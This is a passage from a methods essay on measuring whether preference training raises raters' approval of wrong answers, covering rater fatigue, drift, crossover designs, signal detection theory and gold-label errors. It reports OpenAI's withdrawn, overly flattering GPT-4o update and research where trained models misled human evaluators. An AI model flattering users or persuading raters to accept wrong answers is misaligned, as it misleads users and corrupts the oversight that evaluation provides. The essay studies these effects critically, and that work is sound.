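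Matching avoids assuming a particular relationship between length and preference. Researchers calculate the win rate using only pairs of similar length, for instance those within 10% of each other. This discards data. If only 30 of 200 questions produce a match, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points with one verdict per question. The matched questions may also be unusual, perhaps because they need only a short answer, and the problem of comparing weak answers with strong ones remains. Matching on length does not control for tone or layout, which may also help raters recognise the model.

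Researchers can instead have both models write to the same length. This avoids discarding questions, but a range such as 24 to 48 tokens still lets one model write up to twice as much as the other. A strict limit also changes the task, because the comparison then measures how well the models write short answers, which may differ from how well they answer without a limit. Even at identical lengths, one model may sound more confident or make more factual claims, and either can be persuasive in itself.

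To test the effect of padding, researchers could have an editor lengthen a random half of the reference model's answers without adding information. If the trained model won 65% of comparisons with the original answers and 57% with the padded ones, padding would have lowered its win rate by 8 points. The padding would need to resemble the trained model's writing, because clumsy filler might put raters off. Researchers could also use gold labels to check whether padding made raters more likely to approve wrong answers.

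## Learning, fatigue and carryover across rating sessions

A rater may score the first answer and the hundredth differently even if they are equally good. By the hundredth, the rater knows the task better, has learned some of the models' habits, is probably tired, and compares each answer with earlier ones. If one model's answers mostly come early and the other's late, these changes in the rater can look like an effect of preference training.

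Suppose raters judge all the reference model's answers first and all the trained model's afterwards. Raters who have learned the task find more errors, so they approve fewer of the trained model's answers and hide some of its improvement. (Practice has the opposite effect if beginners tend to reject correct answers that they can't follow.) Tired raters check less, so they miss more of the trained model's mistakes and exaggerate its improvement. Familiarity with a model's habits can raise or lower its ratings. A rater may come to find its layout easy to read, or may notice after 20 answers that its confident opening is no sign of a correct answer. A standard carried over from the reference model can also shift ratings in either direction. After a run of poor answers, a rater may think a mediocre one looks good, or may keep giving low marks.

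### Practice changes verdicts

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The second time, they took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6 and felt more certain of their answers. Although the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, they kept only about 65% of the original ones.

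The later labels were probably a little better. A language model given 30 examples with the later labels agreed slightly more with the annotators' majority verdicts on other texts than one given the earlier labels. But the task had no gold labels to confirm the improvement, and practice may not explain the whole change because the annotators had attended a question-and-answer session after the first round. They reported a heavier workload at the end than at the start, which suggests that people can learn and tire at the same time.

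*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a project in which annotators checked whether sources supported what models had written. The annotators became faster at every task, and audits by a project lead showed that the quality of their work on summaries rose from one round to the next.

It is harder to find out whether raters also learn a particular model's habits. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. As training progressed, it replaced the models that wrote the answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters increasingly judged the two answers to be about equally good. Meta attributes this to better models making the choice harder. But raters were also gaining experience, and new ones kept joining, so the change could have come partly from them.

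### Fatigue and drift

Long projects can wear raters down. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. As the work went on, two of the students more often gave the same label several times in a row, possibly because they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

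The students sped up too, but the biggest increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. It was 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The delay may not have caused the disagreement, however. The longest delays came in the last batches, near the end of the university semester, when the students may also have been more tired or busier. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may also have been in the same room, where they could have discussed it.

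Standards can also shift suddenly. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked annoying uses of antithesis in research papers. They labelled the first and second batches on different days, and one annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) mentions that the same crowdworker evaluation gave different results on different days of the week.

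Some judgments change little between sessions. Qiu and colleagues had annotators rate how similar two model answers were, then rate the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Every new rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. However, a consistent one-point shift would still matter in a study of approval.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that a reward model would then learn the shift. Hiring more raters doesn't remove a shift they all share. The paper does not measure this effect, which would be difficult to check in existing data because preference datasets usually don't record how long raters had been working, when they took breaks or what they had seen before.

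### Standards carried over from earlier answers

An answer can raise or lower the rating of the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed crowdworkers' ratings of machine translations, made in batches of 100, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-rated one, so raters seem to have used the previous score as an anchor. Among workers who passed the quality checks, the effect shrank as they progressed through the batch.

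The same researchers found the opposite pattern in two tasks with yes-or-no answers. Workers became less likely to give an answer they had just given. They may have been contrasting each item with the last, or expecting the answers to alternate more often than they really did.

An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a run of very subjective texts made signs of objectivity stand out more, which led to lower subjectivity scores for the texts that followed. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which the relevance of the first 20 documents affected people's ratings of the next 28. It also describes assessors who avoided very high or low scores at the start, apparently to save them for later. If raters of language models do the same, a study that always began with the better model would understate its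 quality.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how the full set of items affects the rating of each one. In an earlier test, listeners had rated 187 speech sources, mostly synthetic voices, on a five-point scale. New listeners heard only the 11 best, five of which were recordings of real people. One synthetic voice scored 1.28 points lower than before. No sample from these 11 had received the lowest rating in the original test, but many did in the new one. Some of the fall could be chance, because a voice selected for its high score may have been lucky the first time, but that doesn't explain why listeners now used the bottom of the scale.

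Earlier documents can also affect how AI judges score later ones, and the direction of the effect can differ between models. With one arrangement of documents in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-4 gave documents higher relevance scores on nine topics when they followed a less relevant set, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave them lower scores on five.

### When the two models' ratings are months apart

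Suppose raters approve 52% of the reference model's answers in January. The developer trains the model further, and in June the same raters approve 66% of the trained model's answers. The 14-point rise combines the effect of training with any change in the raters. Statistical adjustment can't separate the two, because the raters judged only the reference model in January and only the trained model in June.

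Comparing scores from different studies can be misleading. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 out of 5 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. The studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Cooper and Yamagishi think the drop may partly reflect the better systems that listeners heard alongside Tacotron 2.

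The repair is to keep the January answers and have raters judge them again in June, mixed with the new ones and with nothing to mark them as old. If approval of these same answers has risen from 52% to 58%, the answers can't be responsible. The raters' standards have drifted by 6 points, and 8 points of the gain remain:

66 − 52 = (58 − 52) + (66 − 58)

14 = 6 of drift + 8 of training

The remaining 8 points are the difference between the two models in June. The January verdicts don't affect that figure, but they show how wrong the original comparison would have been.

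Measuring drift takes a fair number of repeated judgments. Suppose raters judge 200 old answers again, changing 24 verdicts from reject to approve and 12 from approve to reject. The approval rate rises by 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With 800 answers and the same pattern, the margin would be about 3 points.

Raters who remember an old answer may repeat their old verdict, which hides some of the drift. New raters won't remember it, but then the difference between January and June also reflects the change of raters. The trained model's answers could also make the old ones look worse. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a speech study in which three older systems lost a full point when listeners rated them alongside four modern ones. Researchers can test for this by having some raters judge the old answers again without the trained model's answers. Suppose approval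 of the old answers was 70% in January, and in June it is 61% when they are judged separately and 58% in the mixed set. The trained model's answers have then probably lowered approval by about 3 points, and the drift is about 9.

### Each rater judges both models in turn

A crossover design, common in drug trials, avoids the gap of several months by having each rater judge both models in separate sessions. A strict rater therefore lowers the approval of both. Researchers randomly assign half the raters to start with the reference model and the rest with the trained one.

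To work out the effect of bias in this design, let r be approval of the reference model's answers in a first session, and t approval of the trained model's. Let p be the change in approval in any second session due to learning, fatigue or drift. Let c_r be the carryover from judging the reference model first, and c_t the carryover from judging the trained model first.

| Raters | First session | Second session | Trained minus reference |
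|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model first | r | t + p + c_r | (t − r) + p + c_r |
| Trained model first | t | r + p + c_t | (t − r) − p − c_t |

Averaging the two results in the last column cancels p and gives:

estimated difference = (t − r) − (c_t − c_r) / 2

The estimate is the true difference minus half the difference in carryover. If carryover is the same for both models, it cancels like any other change between sessions.

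For example, if the true approval rates are 60% for the reference model and 70% for the trained model, second sessions might add 3 points to either rate. The reference model's poorer answers make the trained model look better afterwards, so c_r is +2, while the trained model's better answers make the reference model look worse, so c_t is −4. Raters who start with the reference model approve 60% and then 75%, a difference of 15 points. Those who start with the trained model approve 70% and then 59%, a difference of 11. The average is 13 points, which overstates the true gain of 10. If raters instead kept giving marks close to their earlier ones, the study would understate the gain.

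Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, simulated 4,000 small trials to check the effect of carryover. The treatment raised a balance score by 2 points, and 1 point carried over into the next period. The standard analysis gave an average effect of 1.5, as the formula predicts. Adding a carryover term brought the average back to 2.0 but tripled the variance of the estimate. This statistical model also used a baseline measurement from before the first treatment. In a study of language models, raters could provide a similar baseline by first judging answers that neither model wrote.

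Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. A day off may help tired raters, but it won't make them forget what they have learned. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, notes that a washout removes only biological carryover and can't undo a change in people's behaviour.

Two more groups of raters can help to measure carryover. In the design that *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) proposes for testing websites, one extra group gets the old version in both periods and another gets the new version in both. With language models, researchers could then check whether raters' second-session verdicts on the trained model's answers depend on which model they judged first. But half the raters would never judge both models, so the comparison between models would be less precise.

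### Why a preliminary test for carryover misleads

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for handling carryover that works badly, though it seems sensible. Researchers first test for carryover. If the test finds none, they analyze data from the whole crossover. If it finds some, they analyze only the first session, which carryover can't have affected.

The test adds up each rater's two sessions and compares the totals between the groups. In the table, the reference-first total is r + t + p + c_r and the trained-first total is r + t + p + c_t, so any difference should come from carryover. But the groups contain different people, and differences in how strictly they rate can easily hide carryover or be mistaken for it.

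Suppose there is no carryover, but the raters who start with the trained model are 8 points more lenient. Using the same true rates and ignoring p, they approve 78% and then 68%, while the other group approves 60% and then 70%. The crossover correctly gives a difference of 10 points, because each rater's leniency cancels. But the totals are 146 and 130, which looks like carryover. A researcher who follows the test and keeps only the first session gets 78 − 60, or 18 points, which is 8 too many because the leniency that made the totals differ also inflates the first-session difference.

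According to Koner, Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the two-stage procedure produces too many false positives even when there is no carryover. Its confidence intervals are also unreliable. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (Kabaila and Vicendese, 2011) explains that, in the worst cases, they contain the true value far less often than their stated confidence level implies. Senn was still arguing against the procedure in *Viewpoint* (2022). *SmartWalkCoach* (2026), a study of an AI walking companion, uses a similar test and treats a non-significant result as a sign that carryover is absent, although a weak test often misses carryover that is present.

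Researchers should therefore choose the analysis before seeing the data. If they expect strong carryover, they can plan only one session per rater, which removes carryover between the models but requires many more raters. Under Koner's formulas, a one-session study needs four times as many raters to be equally precise if lasting differences between raters vary as much as one rater's results do from session to session.

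### Mixing the models within a session

Mixing both models' answers in every session is often simpler. Each model then gets a similar share of early and late positions, so tiredness or a change of standards affects both about equally. Each rater needs a separate random order. In the translation data, all the crowdworkers who scored a batch saw it in the same order, and averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues explain that with separate orders, order effects become random noise that averages out.

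Mixing both models' answers in one session doesn't remove contrast effects, however. Raters who see only the reference model might approve 60% of its answers, and those who see only the trained model might approve 70%. In a mixed session, raters judge each model against the other, and the rates might become 56% and 72%. Randomising the order can't prevent this, because every rater still sees both models. The mixed session would show how different the models seem to people who know both, but few users know both.

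Researchers can analyse a mixed session with a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes the differences between individual raters and questions:

logit P(approve) = a + m × model + s × position + rater + item

Here "model" is 1 for the trained model's answer and 0 for the reference model's, and "position" runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end. The coefficient m is the trained model's lead, and s is the change in approval over the session. The "rater" term adjusts for each person's leniency, and the "item" term adjusts for each question. Both sets of adjustments are treated as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, so that 20 verdicts from one lenient person don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

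With a = 0.2, m = 0.5 and s = 0.3, a typical rater's approval of the reference model's answers rises from 55% to 62% during the session, and approval of the trained model's rises from 67% to 73%. Neither rise counts towards the trained model's lead.

The basic statistical model assumes that the trained model's lead stays constant. If raters tire of the trained model's habits, the statistical model needs an extra term, k × model × position. With k = −0.5, the lead would disappear by the end of the session. If raters work on several days, the statistical model also needs a term for each session, because a straight line would fit a sudden jump between days poorly. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) cites a recommendation to use mixed models for crossover data instead of simple significance tests.

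### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a well-designed rating session can't show how people will feel about a model after using it for weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable.

Before launching the update, OpenAI let a small number of users try it and compared models using the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these users seemed to like the model, and automated tests of its behaviour were generally positive. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision.

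OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The withdrawn model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Someone furious with a colleague may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side, and they give that rating before they find out what happens when they act on the reply.

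OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is plausible, but the dates suggest that it wasn't the whole problem, because the flattery became obvious within days. Many more people were using the model by then, and OpenAI's pre-launch checks had included no specific test for sycophancy.

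The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings from user tests to help decide whether the model was ready, so any preference users had for agreement would have affected both the training and that decision. OpenAI published no approval figures, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

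OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and consider an earlier testing phase for volunteers. To measure the effect of longer exposure, researchers could randomly assign people to use one of the two models for several weeks, ask them at regular intervals how much they approve of it, and later ask how its advice turned out. They would also need to follow up with people who stopped using their assigned model. Otherwise approval could rise only because dissatisfied users had left.

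## Separating gains in correctness from gains in false approval

Blinding, balanced order and mixed sessions make the comparison between two models fair, but they can't show whether the answers raters approved were right. Approval may rise because more answers are correct, because raters approve more of the correct ones, or because they approve more of the wrong ones. If every answer has a gold label, researchers can measure how much each contributed.

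### Approval of right and wrong answers

Every approved answer is either correct or wrong, so approval is the sum of two shares:

approval = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

p is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers raters approve, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers they approve. The table gives an invented example with 100 questions.

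| | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 60 |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 35 (TPR 70%) | 48 (TPR 80%) |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 20 (FPR 40%) | 24 (FPR 60%) |
| Approval | 55% | 72% |

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. A judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones makes a model look more accurate than it is if the true accuracy is below 75%, and less accurate if it is above. Solving the equation for p corrects the error:

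p = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

To collect fewer gold labels, a researcher might measure TPR and FPR on the reference model's answers and use the same rates for the trained model. In the example, that gives the trained model an accuracy of (72 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 107%. An accuracy above 100% is clearly wrong, but a smaller error would look plausible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case among biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For two AI judges, TPR exceeded FPR by 9 and 18 points on one model's answers, but by 38 and 53 points on another's. Using one set of rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was less accurate than the other. Preference training can change how easily people judge a model's answers, so a before-and-after study needs gold labels for both models.

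### Splitting the rise into three parts

The 17-point rise in the example divides exactly into three parts, where each mean is the average of the before and after values:

change in approval = change in p × (mean TPR − mean FPR) + mean p × change in TPR + mean (1 − p) × change in FPR

| Source of the rise | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| More answers are correct | 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.50) | 2.5 |
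| Raters approve more of the correct answers | 0.55 × 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Raters approve more of the wrong answers | 0.45 × 0.20 | 9 |

Ten more correct answers per 100 raise the approval rate by only 2.5 percentage points because raters would have approved many of the wrong answers anyway. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises its chance of approval by 25 percentage points on average. If raters approved right and wrong answers equally often, a gain in correctness wouldn't raise approval.

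Averaging the two models' values makes the parts add up to the total of 17 points. The parts would be 3, 5 and 10 points (18 in total) using only the reference model's values, and 2, 6 and 8 points (16 in total) using only the trained model's.

Falsely approved answers rose by four, from 20 to 24. The higher FPR added nine, which are the 9 points in the last row, but the trained model also gave ten fewer wrong answers, which removed five false approvals at the mean FPR of 50%. The false-approval share, which rose from 20% to 24%, is the useful measure for a user who wants to know how often they will accept a wrong answer, while someone studying what training did to the wrong answers needs the FPR.

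A small gain in correctness doesn't show that training favoured persuasion over accuracy, because accuracy may have had little room to rise. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* raises this objection to the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Measuring the false positive rate (FPR) also takes many answers, since only wrong answers count toward it. With 100 answers from each model, the 95% margin of error around the 20-point rise is itself about 20 points. With 1,000 answers from each, it is about 6 points if the verdicts are independent.

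### Recovering the shares from published totals

A paper may report approval, correctness and the raters' error rate without giving TPR and FPR for all answers. The error rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label, so it consists of approved wrong answers and rejected correct ones. Adding it to approval counts each approved wrong answer twice and each correct answer once. Subtracting p and halving the result leaves the false-approval share:

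false-approval share = (approval + error rate − p) / 2

true-approval share = (approval − error rate + p) / 2

The same formulas work for changes:

change in false-approval share = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in p) / 2

change in true-approval share = (change in approval − change in error rate + change in p) / 2

In the example, raters misjudged 35 of the reference model's answers (20 wrong ones approved and 15 correct ones rejected) and 36 of the trained model's (24 and 12). The false-approval share therefore rose by (17 + 1 − 10) / 2, or 4 points, and the true-approval share by (17 − 1 + 10) / 2, or 13. Someone looking only at the error rate, which rose by 1 point, would have missed the 20-point rise in the FPR.

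If a paper gives the totals for each model and not just the changes, dividing the false-approval share by 1 − p gives the FPR, and dividing the true-approval share by p gives the TPR. The three-part split then needs no further data. But if the paper rounds all six totals to the nearest point, the recovered change in either share can be off by as much as 1.5 points.

All the totals must come from the same answers, weighted in the same way. Wen and colleagues calculated approval, correctness and the error rate for all questions, but the FPR only for questions that both models got wrong. Their published FPR therefore can't be combined with their overall p in the identity.

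The formulas also work only with yes-or-no verdicts. Wen and colleagues' raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only the top two counted as approval. An unsure rater was therefore counted as rejecting the answer, which was scored as a mistake whenever the answer was correct.

### Poorer discrimination or greater readiness to approve

The 5.5 points from approving more correct answers could mean that the trained model explained its correct answers better, for instance by adding that bread goes stale in the fridge because starch hardens faster in the cold, instead of only stating that it does. They could also mean that raters approved answers more readily, since raters who said yes to everything would have a perfect TPR.

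Signal detection theory helps to separate these possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for correct answers but varies a good deal. The rater approves any answer whose impression passes a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version, in which the impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how much it takes to get a yes:

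d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25. For the reference model, d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14. For the trained model, d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. Raters became worse at telling right from wrong and also readier to approve. (Some studies of error detection treat rejection as the positive response, which reverses the sign of c.)

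If only the raters' criterion had changed, the FPR would have risen from 40% to 56%. Poorer discrimination raised it by another 4 points, to 60%. The TPR would have risen from 70% to 83%, but poorer discrimination limited the rise to 80%. Raters approved more correct answers because they had become more willing to approve answers in general, including wrong ones, so the higher TPR doesn't show that they had become better at recognising correct answers.

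The calculation can't show whether raters lowered their threshold or all the answers began to look better. But blinded raters who see both models' answers in one session can't apply a softer standard to the trained model unless they recognise it. If raters used a single threshold, the figures mean that the trained model's wrong answers looked better than the reference model's by 0.51 standard deviations, and its correct answers by 0.32. A more confident tone or a tidier layout could have this effect.

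Presentation alone can move an AI judge's criterion, though people might react differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke one, and the reviews always included the evidence of the breach. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its choice, and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors whichever account they read. But as the account became more detailed, one judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Labelling the reviews greatly reduced false rejections but didn't eliminate them. A study that reported only how many errors the judges caught would have missed the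 rise in false rejections.

Raters' expectations can also shift the criterion. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes such misses mainly to a change in criterion, not to poorer discrimination. If preference training makes errors rarer, raters who judge the trained model in a separate session might likewise stop expecting errors and approve a larger share of those that remain. But the effect depends on feedback. Raters in a model comparison usually don't learn whether their verdicts were right, and in some classification tasks without feedback, people began to see the rare category more readily.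 Mixing both models' answers in one session avoids the problem, because raters then have one expectation for both.

The values of d′ and c depend on the assumption of two normal curves of equal width. A five-step confidence scale allows a partial check of this assumption because it provides four possible cut-offs between yes and no. If the assumption holds, d′ should be about the same at each cut-off.

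### When training removes the obvious errors

FPR can rise without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Suppose a reference model makes 50 errors in 100 answers. Thirty are obvious, and raters approve 20% of them. The other 20 are subtle, and raters approve 70% of those. Raters therefore approve 20 of the 50 wrong answers (6 + 14), an FPR of 40%.

Training then fixes 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Raters approve 2 of the 10 remaining obvious errors and the same 14 subtle ones, or 16 of the 30 remaining wrong answers. The FPR has risen to 53%, even though those wrong answers are unchanged. The false-approval share has fallen from 20% to 16%, so users are better off.

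The three-part split is misleading in this case. If raters approve 70% of correct answers from either model, approval rises from 55% to 65%. The whole rise comes from the 20 fixed errors, of which raters used to approve 4 and now approve 14. But the split attributes only 4.7 points to more correct answers and 5.3 to a higher FPR, because it uses an average FPR of 47% for answers that raters had approved only 20% of the time. Signal detection theory doesn't solve the problem either, because d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.44 even though raters judge each kind of answer exactly as before.

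Better models seem to make errors that are harder to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check mathematical solutions written by all three. Each found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

Selection can also change the TPR. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models to solve problems and to check solutions. The checkers accepted correct solutions less often when the problems were harder, partly because they worked out their own answer and got it wrong. If human raters do the same, the TPR may fall when a model learns to solve hard problems. For example, raters might approve 80% of the 50 answers that were already correct but only half of 10 newly correct answers to hard questions. The TPR would then fall to 75%, even though the raters had not become worse at judging any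 of the answers.

### Questions that both models get wrong

Comparing the FPR only on questions that both models get wrong excludes the errors that training fixed. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, this leaves 30 questions, and raters approve 53% of each model's answers to them, so the apparent rise in the FPR disappears.

With gold labels for each question, researchers can sort the questions into four groups. The next table shows one way the totals in the first example (50 and 60 correct answers, approval of 55% and 72%) could arise.

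| Questions | Number | Reference answers approved | Trained answers approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 45 | 32 | 37 | +5 |
| Only the trained model right | 15 | 3 | 11 | +8 |
| Only the reference model right | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both models wrong | 35 | 17 | 21 | +4 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 72 | +17 |

On the questions that both models got wrong, the FPR rose 11 points, from 49% to 60%, compared with 20 points for all wrong answers. Almost half the rise in approval came from the 15 questions where training replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Readers can't work out these figures from published totals alone, because other divisions of the questions would fit the same totals.

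Medical statisticians face the same underlying problem in trials in which some patients die. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* (2018) describe a trial with 336 intensive-care patients on ventilators. Doctors regularly interrupted sedation for half of them, and 58% of that group survived, compared with 39% under standard care. Comparing the mental function of the two groups of survivors would not isolate the treatment's effect, because the treated survivors probably include patients who would have died under standard care, which makes the two groups different kinds of people.

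Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin gave a general solution in 2002, called principal stratification. It sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. Some would die either way, some would survive only with the new treatment, some only with the old one, and some with either. The treatment a patient receives can't change which group they belong to, so it is fair to compare the treatments among patients who would survive either way.

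Raters can falsely approve an answer only if it is wrong, so a wrong answer in a model comparison corresponds to a surviving patient in a trial. The questions that both models get wrong correspond to the patients who would survive under either treatment. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows the survival rate under each treatment but not which patients would survive under both, because each patient receives only one treatment. Two models can answer the same question, so we can see which questions both get wrong and which only one does.

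A model's answers vary between attempts. If two models each get a question right half the time, independently, both answers in a single pair will be wrong a quarter of the time. Groups based on one pair of answers per question therefore describe those saved answers, not fixed properties of the questions. Collecting several answers per question from each model shows how often it gets that question wrong.

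Two wrong answers to the same question can also differ in how easy they are to detect. Zhou and colleagues measured how often checkers rejected wrong solutions, using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The stronger models' wrong solutions contained fewer superficial mistakes such as self-contradictions. Comparing models only on problems they have all got wrong therefore doesn't rule out that a more able model simply makes subtler mistakes.

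The type of task affects how serious this is. Wen and colleagues cut each of their reading questions down to two options, so if both models were wrong, they had chosen the same option and could differ only in how they argued for it. Two faulty programs can fail in different ways. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the reference model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program again passed 26.8%, but the reference model's passed 58.3%. Both of the trained model's programs passed every test the rater wrote. Being closer to correct might explain why a rater accepted the first program, but not why one accepted the second. Researchers could look for a general pattern by comparing pairs of programs that pass a similar share of the full tests.

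Restricting the questions also leaves fewer answers to analyse. To address this, Wen and colleagues chose 200 of their 250 questions from those where both models were right or both were wrong, balancing the two groups. They drew the other 50 from questions where only one model was right, and reweighted the results to estimate the rates for all questions.

The restricted FPR leaves out some errors that users would experience. In the table, it excludes five questions on which training replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and raters approved three of those wrong answers. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes a similar point about medicine, where it may be unclear how to use an effect in a small group of patients to make decisions. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs the false-approval share across all questions.

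### Refusals as a third outcome

A model that says "I don't know" has given neither a correct answer nor a false one, so the identity needs another term:

approval = correct share × TPR + wrong share × FPR + refused share × approval rate for refusals

In the earlier example, training changed the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals from 40, 20 and 40 to 50, 40 and 10. If raters approve 80% of correct answers, 50% of wrong ones and 10% of refusals for both models, approval rises from 46% to 61% only because the mix of responses changes. The false-approval share doubles from 10% to 20% because the trained model guesses more often, while the FPR stays at 50%.

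Counting refusals as wrong answers would falsely suggest that training made the model better at persuading raters to approve wrong answers. Raters would then have approved 14 of the reference model's 60 "wrong" responses and 21 of the trained model's 50, so the FPR would appear to rise from 23% to 42%. Questions that one model refused and the other got wrong would also count as questions that "both models got wrong". Raters seldom approve refusals, so the model that refused less would look more deceptive. If refusals are a separate outcome, the two models have nine possible combinations of outcomes instead of four, and the restricted FPR should include only pairs of wrong answers.

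Some responses are hard to classify. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), models that lacked the requested information often produced something related without disclosing the gap, and evaluators rarely objected. Gold labels need rules for such replies and for questions with no answer, where a refusal is correct.

### Mistakes in the gold labels

Gold labels contain mistakes too, and even random ones can make the FPR appear to rise, because as a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of its answers labelled wrong are actually correct. Suppose raters always approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and 5% of the gold labels are wrong. If the reference model gets 50 of 100 questions right, about 2.5 of the 50 answers labelled wrong are actually correct, and the measured FPR is 42.5%. If the trained model gets 90 right, about 4.5 of the 14 answers labelled wrong are actually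 correct. Raters rightly approve most of these, so the measured FPR is 56%, even though they still approve only 40% of wrong answers.

Gold labels that repeat the raters' mistakes have the opposite effect. In the first example, raters approved 24 of the trained model's 40 wrong answers. If the gold labels also wrongly marked ten of those 24 as correct, the model would appear to have 70 correct answers instead of 60, and its measured FPR would be 14 out of 30, or 47% instead of 60%. Part of the rise in false approval would be counted as a gain in correctness.

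This is a particular risk when a language model supplies the labels. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which an AI checker had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems. Adding more AI checkers helps less when they make similar errors. The review mentions nine leading models that, for this reason, were together worth about two independent votes.

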